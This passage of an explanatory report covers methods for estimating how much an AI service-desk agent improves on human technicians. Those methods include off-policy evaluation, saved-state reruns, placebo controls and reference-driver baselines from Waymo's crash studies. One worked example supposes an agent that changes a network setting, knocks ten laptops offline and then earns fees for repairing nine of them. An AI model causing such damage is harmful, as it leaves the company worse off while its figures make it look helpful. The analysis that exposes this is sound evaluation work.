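Here n is the number of logged tickets, s is what was known about a ticket, a is the technician's action and r is the result. π_agent(a | s) and π_tech(a | s) are the probabilities that the agent and the technicians would choose that action in that situation.

Suppose technicians facing a network fault reset the adapter 20% of the time and restart the laptop 80% of the time, while the agent would do the reverse. In 100 logged tickets, 15 of the 20 resets worked and 40 of the 80 restarts worked, for an overall success rate of 55%. Each reset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each restart a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The agent's estimated success rate is (15 × 4 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 70%.

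For a repair with several steps, the analyst multiplies the weights of the steps. If the technician takes five actions, each of which the agent would choose with probability 0.8 and technicians with probability 0.2, the ticket's weight is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024. The agent would follow that sequence on 33% of tickets, but technicians follow it on about one in 3,125. A log of 1,000 tickets has a 73% chance of containing no such ticket, in which case the estimate leaves out a third of the agent's behaviour. If the log contains one and the repair worked, that ticket alone adds 1,024 / 1,000 to the estimated success rate, pushing it above 100%. Jiang and Li (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of such estimates easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

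The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, shows how bad the problem is. It is roughly the number of equally weighted tickets that would be as informative. For the 100 single-step tickets above it is about 31, and for 1,000 tickets with five such steps each it is about 3.

Analysts can lower the variance of the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets. This also keeps the estimated success rate from exceeding 100%, but it introduces some bias, which shrinks as the log grows. They can also cap the weights. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which evaluates treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, caps the ratio for each step at 10. That cap would not change the ratios of 4 in this example, and a cap below 4 would understate how often the agent takes actions that technicians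 rarely take.

### The doubly robust correction

The doubly robust estimate adds a model that predicts the result of each action, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single step:

V = average of [V̂(s) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a))]

R̂(s, a) is the predicted result of the logged action, and V̂(s) is the predicted result of letting the agent choose. Suppose the model predicts that resets work 70% of the time and restarts 50%. The agent's predicted success rate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. The log shows 15 successful resets, and the model predicted 14. The extra success has a weight of 4, so it adds 4 / 100, or 4 percentage points. The predicted success rate for restarts was right, so restarts add nothing, and the estimate is again 70%.

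Jiang and Li extended the correction to sequences by working backwards from the last step. Without the discount that they apply to later rewards, the formula is:

V(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + V(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

V(t) is the estimated value of everything from step t onwards, and Q̂ is the model's prediction of that value after the logged action. When the predictions are good, the terms that the weights multiply are small, so the variance is usually much lower. The name refers to the two ways the estimate can be right. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the estimate is good if either the model is accurate or the probabilities behind the logged actions are known. But even a perfect model can't remove the randomness in the results, and large weights magnify it.

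*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used records of 500 patients to compare automated treatment policies with what clinicians did. In one policy, a language model trained on clinicians' behaviour proposed treatments and a second model chose among them. Its doubly robust estimate was 0.214 above the clinicians' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), while a language model without that training or the second model did worse than the clinicians. However, the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the clinicians' estimated behaviour. For two of the other policies, the doubly robust estimate and one based only on predicted outcomes had opposite signs. The favourable result is a reason to run a trial but doesn't show that the policy would save patients.

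### Actions and information missing from the log

This works only if the technicians sometimes took the actions the agent would take. If no technician rewrote a login script, the log holds no results to reweight, and any estimate for that action comes entirely from the model. An analyst can drop the tickets on which the agent would take an action no technician took, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that such trimming typically changes the population the estimate describes. For the service desk, it would leave out the action the managers most want to know about. The desk must also still work as it did when the technicians made the log. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives an industrial example where this condition fails because the equipment has since worn out.

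The probabilities are another difficulty, because people don't record how likely they were to choose each action. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) estimated clinicians' probabilities from their actions in the most similar recorded situations. For language models, an action may be a long text that no log contains word for word, and *OTROPE* (2026) describes probability ratios for whole responses as highly unstable. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids ratios by training a model of the environment on the logs and letting the new agent act inside it. The estimate then depends on how well that model predicts the environment's response to actions that are rare in the logs.

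A more serious problem arises when technicians act on information that the log omits. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, observe that clinicians rely on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, much of which is missing from the medical record. The following example adapts one in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) to the service desk. Suppose half of all callers mention that they have just changed their password, and nobody logs it. For these callers, clearing the saved passwords is worth 2 points and restarting is worth nothing. For everyone else, clearing is worth nothing and restarting is worth 1 point. Technicians, who hear what the caller says, choose correctly 80% of the time and average 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

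An agent that always clears the saved passwords would average 1.0. But 80% of the callers for whom technicians cleared saved passwords had just changed their passwords, so those tickets average 1.6 in the log. The analyst therefore estimates 1.6 for the agent and concludes that it beats the technicians, when it is worse. A longer log would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

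Namkoong and colleagues show that even a little hidden information at each decision can bias the estimate by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If it makes every ratio 10% too high, the combined weight is 61% too high after five steps and 6.7 times its correct value after 20. To address this, they assume a limit on how far hidden information can shift each choice and calculate the worst case. The resulting range is much more useful when only one decision depends on hidden information. In their sepsis example, they assume that this is the first decision about antibiotics and that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. A service desk is similar if a technician learns something on the phone and then works through a checklist.

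The recorded outcome may also leave out part of what people were trying to achieve. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on judges and algorithms, calls this the omitted payoff problem. For example, a technician who spends ten minutes showing an employee how to avoid a fault looks slow in a log of handling times.

### Running the estimate in reverse

After deployment, the newest logs come from the agent, and managers may want to know how technicians would have handled those tickets. Off-policy evaluation can also run in this direction, with the technicians' probabilities in the numerator of the ratio and the agent's in the denominator. One practical advantage is that software can record the probability of each choice it makes. The company can also have the agent occasionally take a less probable action, so that its log covers more of what technicians would do.

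The technicians' probabilities still have to come from older logs. A harder problem is that the agent has already changed the systems, so reweighting its later logs estimates how technicians would perform after its repairs, not how the desk would have performed if the agent had never been deployed.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses a related method on logs of AI agents whose runs sometimes included an intervention. It subtracts each intervention's estimated effect on the final outcome from the run's score, including its effect on what the agent did next. If a run scored 1 and its two interventions contributed an estimated 0.3 and 0.2, the corrected score is 0.5. The average corrected score over all runs estimates the baseline, which is how the agents would have done without interventions. *Δ-OPE* (2024) estimates the difference in value between two policies from logs made under a third,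 which can take less data than estimating one policy's value.

In both directions, off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen on average under a different policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes this from asking what would have happened in a case that has already turned out another way.

### Errors in the records

All these methods assume that the log correctly records who did what. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) checks this assumption for archived runs of AI agents from two public leaderboards. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), includes a test in which agents change flight reservations for a simulated airline customer.

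The airline test grades a run by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution to show what the final database should look like. The software then adds these actions to the list of the agent's own actions. Liu compared that list with the agents' commands in the raw logs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had issued no commands, but the record showed the complete reference solution. An analyst who used those records as a baseline would credit an earlier system with work it didn't do.

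The grader's extra actions also make replay less reliable. Among records whose reference solution had at least two actions that don't end the conversation, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. These actions sometimes appear in the middle of a record, so cutting off the end doesn't always remove them all.

Missing grades can distort a baseline even more. The airline test grades a run only if the conversation ends in certain ways, and HAL's general-purpose agent often ended it differently. Only 51% of its runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for an agent built for this kind of test. HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded them, the general-purpose agent's success rate on tasks involving the database rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap between the two agents disappeared.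 A company that used the 30% as the baseline for a new agent with a 50% success rate would report an uplift of 20 points instead of 7.

Regrading old records with newer software can introduce further errors. On the second leaderboard, a regrading program rebuilt the environment for four files without some of the tools the original runs had used. The four files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed the new scores as if they were valid.

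HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults in their records and published warnings, but the archived files remain unchanged. Two leaderboards can't show how common such errors are elsewhere. Liu recommends labelling every logged action with the person or program that produced it and reporting the share of runs that were graded. A service desk needs the same labels if automatic scripts run under technicians' accounts, and it should count unchecked tickets separately from failed ones.

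## Defining the baseline by conditions

A condition-defined baseline avoids the main weakness of replay because the people or programs in it can respond when the situation changes. The analyst specifies the actor, the tools, information and time it has, and the goal of the work. The actor then faces the same outside events as the agent, meaning events that would have happened whatever the agent did. The actor's own mistakes and repairs affect the situations it faces later.

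It's easy to leave the goal out of a baseline's description. For example, "a technician with two years' experience and 30 minutes per ticket" could be someone whose bonus depends on closing tickets, who will close some that aren't fixed, or someone whose bonus depends on tickets staying closed, who will take longer over each.

On the service desk, the analyst could start by listing one month's outside events: each disk failure, each dropped laptop, and each employee's first request about a new problem. The agent and the technicians in the baseline both face these events, but their tickets may differ. If the agent repairs the faulty login script in its first week, the 300 monthly lockouts stop in its version of the month but continue in the technicians' version unless a technician also thinks of repairing the script. An employee who gets a poor answer writes again, and that second ticket exists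 only in the version with the poor answer. If the analyst gave both sides the same tickets, the comparison would leave out these differences, which include much of what the agent contributed.

### Branching from a saved state

If the work happens inside software that the company can copy, the analyst can build this comparison directly. The first step is to save the complete state of the system, including files, accounts, open tickets and the conversation so far. The analyst lets the agent carry on from that state and scores the result, then restores the state and lets the alternative carry on under its written conditions. Neither people nor language models act the same way every time, so both sides need several runs. The estimated uplift from that state is the difference between the averages:

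uplift = (1/k) × Σ Y(agent, run j) − (1/k) × Σ Y(alternative, run j)

Here k is the number of runs on each side. Which moment to save is a separate choice that can change the answer.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) branched from 1,036 saved decision points in an AI agent's work in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. At each point, they copied the state once for every kind of action open to the agent, such as asking the user a question or making a change that can't be undone. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn and then let it finish by itself. This produced 3,115 outcomes, whereas an ordinary log would have held one per decision point.

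However, they ran each branch only once, and prove that single runs can rank actions incorrectly. Suppose the agent scores 0.1 higher than a technician on 80% of runs from some state, but on the other 20% it deletes a mailbox and scores 1.0 lower. A single pair of runs favours the agent four times out of five. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.12, so the technician is the better choice.

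### The paired placebo

An analyst who already has a log might save money by running only the alternative and comparing it with the agent's recorded result. Suppose the agent failed on a ticket, and technicians starting from the same saved state resolve it in three runs out of five. The technicians have an advantage of 60 percentage points only if the agent would have failed every time. But the analyst chose this ticket because the agent had failed on it, and the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt.

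*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes a control for this in a benchmark that tests whether one AI model can correct another's mistake. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where it issues refunds, cancels orders and adjusts stock, and a program checks whether the final state is exactly right. When a run fails, a second model reads the record of the run and names one step and one replacement action. The software repeats all the earlier actions to restore the state before that step, checking that every response matches the record byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue, five times in total.

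The control, which Canale and Soulis call a paired placebo, repeats the whole procedure with the agent's own original action at the same step. The score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Both sides of the comparison go through the same restore and restart, so subtracting one result from the other removes the agent's chance of recovering unaided and any effect of the restart.

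In one of their examples, an agent handling a customer's claim for late deliveries sent a faulty email at step 43. Several models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in five runs out of five, compared with one in five after its original email. That gave the replacement a score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five runs, compared with three successes in five after its original refund, so the change scored −60. An analyst who compared those five failures only with the recorded failure would have concluded that the change made no difference, but it seems to have done harm.

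The agent's chance of recovering also depended on where it restarted. In that run, it recovered in none of five restarts from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. The placebo therefore has to start from the same step as the replacement.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. They included a failure only if the agent succeeded at most one time in five when restarted just before its first irreversible action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3, but reached 47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

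When the agent was restarted from a random step with nothing changed, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without subtracting the success rate of this placebo, a model that changed nothing would score 27.7 points. With the subtraction, it scored −0.6. Subtracting the placebo can also change which model scores higher. The agent succeeded after 47.7% of Claude Fable 5.1's corrections and 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's. After subtraction, Fable 5.1 scored 36.1 and Opus 5.5 scored 42.9, because Fable 5.1 more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway.

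A second part of the benchmark shows the effect of changing what the alternative knows. A model watches the run live, without knowing whether it will fail, and may replace one irreversible action. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections were worth 45.2 points when it read the whole run and knew it had failed, and 30.6 when it watched live. Three other models showed no significant difference, so hindsight may not always help. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is still a reason not to show the agent's failed run to a technician who is supposed to represent a desk without the agent.

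These results come from one simulated retailer, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The protocol also changes one action and then hands control back to the same agent, whereas a comparison with technicians replaces everything after the branch. That comparison still needs the same control, so the analyst should rerun the agent from the saved state once for each technician attempt and leave the originally recorded result out of the average.

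### Fresh reruns and reruns with the same randomness

Two runs from the same state can end differently by chance, for example because the language model samples different words or the network is busy. A fresh rerun draws this randomness again, and averaging many fresh reruns estimates what usually happens from that state. A counterfactual rerun keeps the background randomness of the original run and changes only the actor or the instruction, to estimate what would have happened on that particular occasion.

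The second kind needs a structural causal model, which describes each event as a function of its causes and some background noise. For an agent, it could be:

A = f(X, U_A) and Z = g(A, U_Z)

X is the situation and the instruction, A is the action, Z is the result, and the two U terms stand for everything else that affected the action and the result. The analyst infers the U terms from what happened, changes X or A, and recalculates Z with the same U terms.

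For a language model, software can save the noise exactly. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program picks the option with the highest value of

log P(option) + U(option)

Each U is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the agent chooses each option with exactly that option's probability. Suppose an agent would reset a laptop's network adapter with probability 0.7 and restart the laptop with probability 0.3, and the noise values are 0.2 and 0.9. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.16 and −0.30, so the agent resets the adapter. If a new instruction makes both options equally likely, the same noise gives −0.49 and 0.21, and the agent restarts the laptop. The analyst can attribute the switch to the instruction because the noise was the same both times.

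The environment doesn't record the noise behind each outcome, and outcome data alone can't reveal it. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) explains that several noise models can fit the same observed probabilities and still give different counterfactuals. Suppose the agent resolves 75% of tickets and technicians resolve 60%, and the agent has just failed on one. Those rates don't determine whether a technician would have resolved it.

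| Assumption | Chance that a technician would have resolved it |
|---|---|
| The same tickets are hard for both | 0% |
| Success and failure are unrelated | 60% |
| Technicians do well where the agent does badly | 100% |

All three assumptions fit the same uplift of 15 points. To get a single answer, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the environment's noise also follows the Gumbel rule. Under that rule, the observed result stays the same unless the new action makes some other result relatively more likely. The assumption is sensible, but the data can't confirm it.

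Managers who want only the average uplift don't need to settle this, because both kinds of rerun estimate it. Keeping the randomness the same can still save money by reducing the number of runs needed. If the same tickets are hard for both sides, the difference between paired runs is 1 on 15% of tickets and 0 on the rest, with a variance of about 0.13. With unrelated runs the variance is about 0.43, so the analyst needs more than three times as many pairs for the same precision. Reusing a single random seed doesn't guarantee the same outside events, though. If the agent's version of the month uses one extra random number, the timing of every later disk failure may change. Giving disk failures and first requests separate sequences of random numbers prevents this.

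### Two tests with language-model agents

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, tested same-randomness reruns on the control of a 5G base station. An operator writes an instruction, a language model turns it into network settings, and the network returns measurements of speed and delay. The researchers wanted to know what those measurements would have been if the operator had given a different instruction under the same radio conditions. They saved the language model's noise and trained a neural network to infer the 5G network's noise from the measurements. Then they ran the new instruction through a simplified simulator.

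They could check the answers because their "real" network was a detailed simulation, which they could rerun with the same seed. Over 100 cases, the average error in network speed was 0.15 for the same-randomness method, 0.28 for a fresh rerun on the "real" network and 0.33 for a fresh rerun in the simplified simulator. For delay, the average errors were 0.35, 0.52 and 0.60. The language model also wrote a report on each outcome, and a second model judged which method's report was closest to the true one. It chose the same-randomness method in 92 cases and the fresh rerun on the "real" network in the other eight.

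The fresh reruns on the "real" network had the right environment but different chance events, and matching the chance events mattered more for a question about one occasion. However, the simplified simulator closely resembled the system it stood in for, and the method's errors fell as Farzaneh and colleagues made the simulator more realistic. A simulated office full of employees would be a much rougher copy. They can also produce a set of possible reports with a guarantee that, at a chosen rate, at least one is close enough to the truth. They calibrated the guarantee on 150 cases with known counterfactuals, which a live service desk doesn't have.

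Reusing the same token-level noise can also give misleading answers about an agent's choices. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The analyst asks what the same agent would have done on meeting a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely again, because the calculation uses only the symbol "2", and so predicts a reckless act from a cautious agent. An IT agent's menus could cause the same error if option 2 restarts a laptop on one screen and wipes it on another.

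Their solution is to infer the noise for a description of the action, such as "cautious", and then find actions in the new situation that fit the description. In one test, they altered a language model to write about women instead of men and asked how 250 biographies would have read. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and in 4% with their method. In a test on the emotions in online comments, the rates were 32% and 2% for one model and 37% and 5% for another.

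These figures show that the method preserves the feature it is meant to preserve, but nobody knows what the biographies would have said, so the figures don't show that its answers are correct. The models were also small, even for 2025. An analyst who uses the method has to decide which features of an agent's behaviour should carry over, and that decision becomes another condition of the baseline.

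### Reference drivers

Driving is the best-developed example of a condition-defined baseline, because developers and regulators have written down in detail how a human driver would react. It also has baselines from records, namely crash statistics, so we can compare what each kind can show about the same cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tests its software against a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which the car has to respond to a conflict. Waymo compares its software's collisions, and those likely to cause injury, with the model's. The model's response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began:

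response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become apparent, so a sudden danger gets a faster response than one that builds slowly. Waymo can make the test harder or easier by changing the parameter a, which is similar to choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers.

A fifth of a second can decide who wins the comparison. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared:

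| Speed on approach | Response time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.7 seconds | 16 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.7 seconds | Stops in time |

An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 14 mph does better than the reference driver who is slower to respond and worse than the one who responds faster. A driver who had already slowed to 12 mph avoids the collision even with the slower response.

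A dispute about a real crash centers on the effect of approach speed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Police reported no injuries.

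In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, said Waymo should release the video to show what the child was doing before she emerged. NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car had been cautious enough. As critics called for Waymo to suspend its service, the company repeated that its system had made the crash much less severe, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

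Waymo and Koopman could both be right. Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, so it tests the driver's reaction but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school. Koopman sets different conditions, including that the driver knows what drop-off time is like and acts on that knowledge earlier.

Waymo has since published a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which Waymo (2026) describes as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* reports that the model updates its estimates as a situation develops and allows for uncertainty about what other road users intend. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior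 in human drivers*, found that it closely reproduced human response times and manoeuvres in two driving-simulator studies, and combined results from earlier research. That is good evidence about how people avoid collisions, but a match with average behaviour can't settle how slowly a careful driver should pass a school, because that is partly a question of standards.

Regulators also use reference drivers. UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), which sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, uses a "competent and careful" human driver as its baseline. It originally covered motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes, as *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) notes. The regulation describes a way to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating what a skilled and attentive driver would achieve in three types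 of scenario. An automated system should avoid any collision that the simulated driver can avoid, but it isn't expected to avoid every collision.

The result depends on how the tester describes the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran driver models through traffic situations as they had occurred and through simplified versions that reduced each situation to a few numbers. The effect of the simplification on the results varied with the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria. Two testers who apply the same standard but describe the scenario differently can therefore disagree about whether a collision was preventable.

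### Crash rates from human records

A crash rate comes from records, but nobody replays it action by action. Every driver behind the figure responded to a real road, so it doesn't have the problem of a recorded trace that ignores what the agent does. The analyst instead has to make sure that the human miles are comparable with the automated ones. For differences in place, the expected number of crashes is:

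expected crashes = Σ (automated miles in each area × human crash rate in that area)

Suppose a fleet drives 8 million miles downtown, where humans have 5 crashes per million miles, and 2 million in the suburbs, where they have 2. Human drivers would have had 44 crashes on the same miles. If the fleet had 22, the reduction is 50%. But if people in the region do only 20% of their driving downtown, their average rate is 2.6 crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have had 26 crashes over the fleet's 10 million miles, and the reduction would be only 15%.

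Waymo's latest figures cover about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares these with the human crash rate over the same distance in the areas where it operates, counting crashes regardless of fault. The last two columns below follow from its rounded figures by arithmetic:

| Crash type | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Waymo / expected | Approximate 95% interval |
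|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 3 / 58 | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 78 / 435 | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 / 1,026 | 79% to 84% |

The intervals aren't Waymo's own. They assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly, so the true uncertainty is larger. The most striking figure, 95%, is based on about three crashes.

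Earlier studies give similar results for injuries. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human baseline. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that this comparison corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. People often don't tell the police about minor crashes, so without a correction the human rate is too low and the automated cars look worse than they are. Too large a correction makes them look better than they are.

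Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the baseline was people driving recent vehicles with driver-assistance features. That baseline is closer to what a human does with existing tools, but using it changed the results little here.

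*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports automated-driving crashes to the federal government. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they become a smaller share of the total. But if a company's crashes of every type doubled, the mix would stay the same, so this method can't show whether automated cars crash less often.

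Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. It also notes that the research was peer reviewed and that the fleet reports its crashes to federal authorities. These checks help answer doubts about the data, but they don't extend the result to rural roads or snow. Quartz describes the human drivers as travelling identical routes, but Waymo (2026) claims only that they drove in the same areas over the same period, so the streets and times of day may have differed.

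The drivers in the crash records also differ from the reference drivers. The average crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whom NIEON excludes by definition, so a car could beat the average by a wide margin and still react worse than an attentive driver. The average is suitable for estimating how automated miles affect injuries in a city, provided they replace typical human miles. If they mostly replace taxi rides, paid drivers are the better comparator, and at least one study of San Francisco has compared Waymo's crash rate with that of Uber drivers. An average rate is of little use in judging a single crash, such as the one in Santa Monica, where investigators need a model of what a specified driver would have done.

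### People, simulators and the height of the bar

An earlier program is the easiest alternative to run under written conditions. If the company has kept the old chatbot and its settings, it can restart it from any saved state. This may not work for a vendor-hosted model, because the vendor can change it. Canale and Soulis note that the only models in their study they could keep at a fixed version were the open-weight ones, which anyone can download and store.

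A human team has to be hired or modelled. Hiring a team shows how people actually behave, but it is slow. Five 30-minute runs from each of 20 saved states would take 50 hours of technicians' time. Each state would also need five different technicians, since someone who had already fixed a fault would remember the fix.

A model of the team is cheaper but can be badly wrong. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) took a driver model from the literature and fitted it to each of 3,279 real lane changes on a motorway. When the researchers put the model in the same conditions as the original drivers, it crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. An automated car that beat this model would get credit for avoiding crashes that human drivers also avoid.

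The simulated world can also distort the comparison. If simulated employees always answer questions promptly and correctly, whichever side asks more questions will do better than it would in a real office. To help catch such errors before using the baseline, the company can take old logs from a month when the agent had not yet been deployed, give the modelled technicians that month's outside events, and check whether they produce about as many tickets, repeat requests and failures as the real desk did. A good match doesn't guarantee that the model will behave sensibly after changes no technician ever made, but a bad match is a clear reason not to use it.

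Whoever writes the conditions can also set a low bar, sometimes without meaning to. A vendor could make its agent look better by specifying a technician with six months' experience and no access to the archive of past fixes. The same concern applies to driving, where Waymo has a commercial interest in the result. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint of the ReD paper, reports that Waymo employed four of the authors and paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. This doesn't make the model wrong, and the authors compared it with human data that others can examine, but an outside body should have a say in how careful the reference driver is. Evaluators can also set the conditions before they see any results, and then report the uplift for several reference drivers or technicians, so that readers can see if the agent beats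 only the slowest of them.

| | Recorded-trace baseline | Condition-defined baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | The actions that people or systems took | The actor, tools, information, time, goal and outside events |
| If the situation changes | The actions stay the same | The actor responds |
| What it requires | Complete and accurate logs | A program to rerun, or people to hire or model, and often a simulator |
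| Main weakness | Fails once the agent departs from the log | Depends on the model, the simulator and who sets the conditions |
| Best suited to | Single decisions and checks on a model | Long tasks in which actions affect later events |
| Example from driving | A human's recorded drive | NIEON, ReD or the driver in Regulation No. 157 |

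## Choosing the moment from which effects are counted

Every baseline needs a branch point, the moment the analyst chooses for the world with the agent and the baseline world to start to differ. The two worlds share everything before that moment, so nothing the agent did earlier can count for or against it. This matters a great deal if the agent can change the systems its tickets come from, but hardly at all if it only repairs faults other people caused.

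### Ten faults and nine repairs

Suppose the service-desk agent changes a network setting and knocks 10 laptops offline. Ten tickets arrive, and the agent repairs 9 of the laptops. If the analyst branches when each ticket opens and compares the agent with no action, the agent gets credit for 9 repairs, because all 10 laptops were already offline at the branch. If the analyst branches before the company deployed the agent, the agent's net effect is one more offline laptop, because none go offline in the baseline.

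The two figures differ by the damage the agent did before the tickets opened:

−10 + 9 = −1

The problem remains when the agent is compared with technicians. If technicians would have repaired 6 of the 10 laptops, the agent's 9 repairs give it an uplift of 3, counted from the moment the tickets open. But the changed setting would have left 4 laptops offline even with technicians making the repairs, so the net effect is still −4 + 3 = −1. Assigning the tickets at random doesn't help either, because the assignment comes after the change. A vendor that charges for each resolved ticket would earn nine fees from this episode.

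Starting the comparison when a ticket is opened is reasonable if the agent had no part in causing the fault. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a study plan published before any results, describes such a comparison. The researchers will return software projects to their state before a human fixed a past issue, have AI agents write their own fixes, and compare the two. This can show whether humans or agents fix a given issue better, but not how many issues the agents would have caused or prevented.

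To count everything the agent caused, the analyst has to branch the counterfactual before the agent arrives, which may be earlier than its first action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent can influence its environment merely by being present. For example, technicians who hear that an agent is coming might stop writing up their fixes, so the branch should come before the announcement.

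A later decision calls for a baseline that branches later. Suppose that after a year the agent's old changes cause 40 faults a month, of which the agent repairs 36 and technicians would repair 30 in its place. Compared with never having deployed the agent, the company has 4 extra unrepaired faults a month. But if the managers are deciding whether to renew the contract, those changes are in place either way. Keeping the agent leaves 4 faults a month and replacing it leaves 10, so renewing could be right even if the company should never have installed the agent. Paying technicians to reverse the changes might be better still, although Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing old changes can do severe harm if other people have since made decisions based on them.

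### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, have worked on a closely related problem. They want agents to complete a task without needless damage, such as carrying a box across a room without breaking a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

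total reward = r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s_t is the state of the environment at step t, a_t is the agent's action, r is the reward for the task and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Breaking a vase scores badly because the agent can then no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

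They compare three choices for the baseline state. In the symbols below, the bracketed number is the step from which the agent does nothing.

| Baseline | Symbol | State used for comparison | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s_0 | The environment when the agent began | Charges the agent for natural change |
| Inaction | s_t^(0) | The environment at step t if the agent had never acted | Can reward undoing good effects |
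| Stepwise inaction | s_t^(t−1) | The environment at step t if the agent had acted until the previous step and then stopped | Can miss delayed effects |

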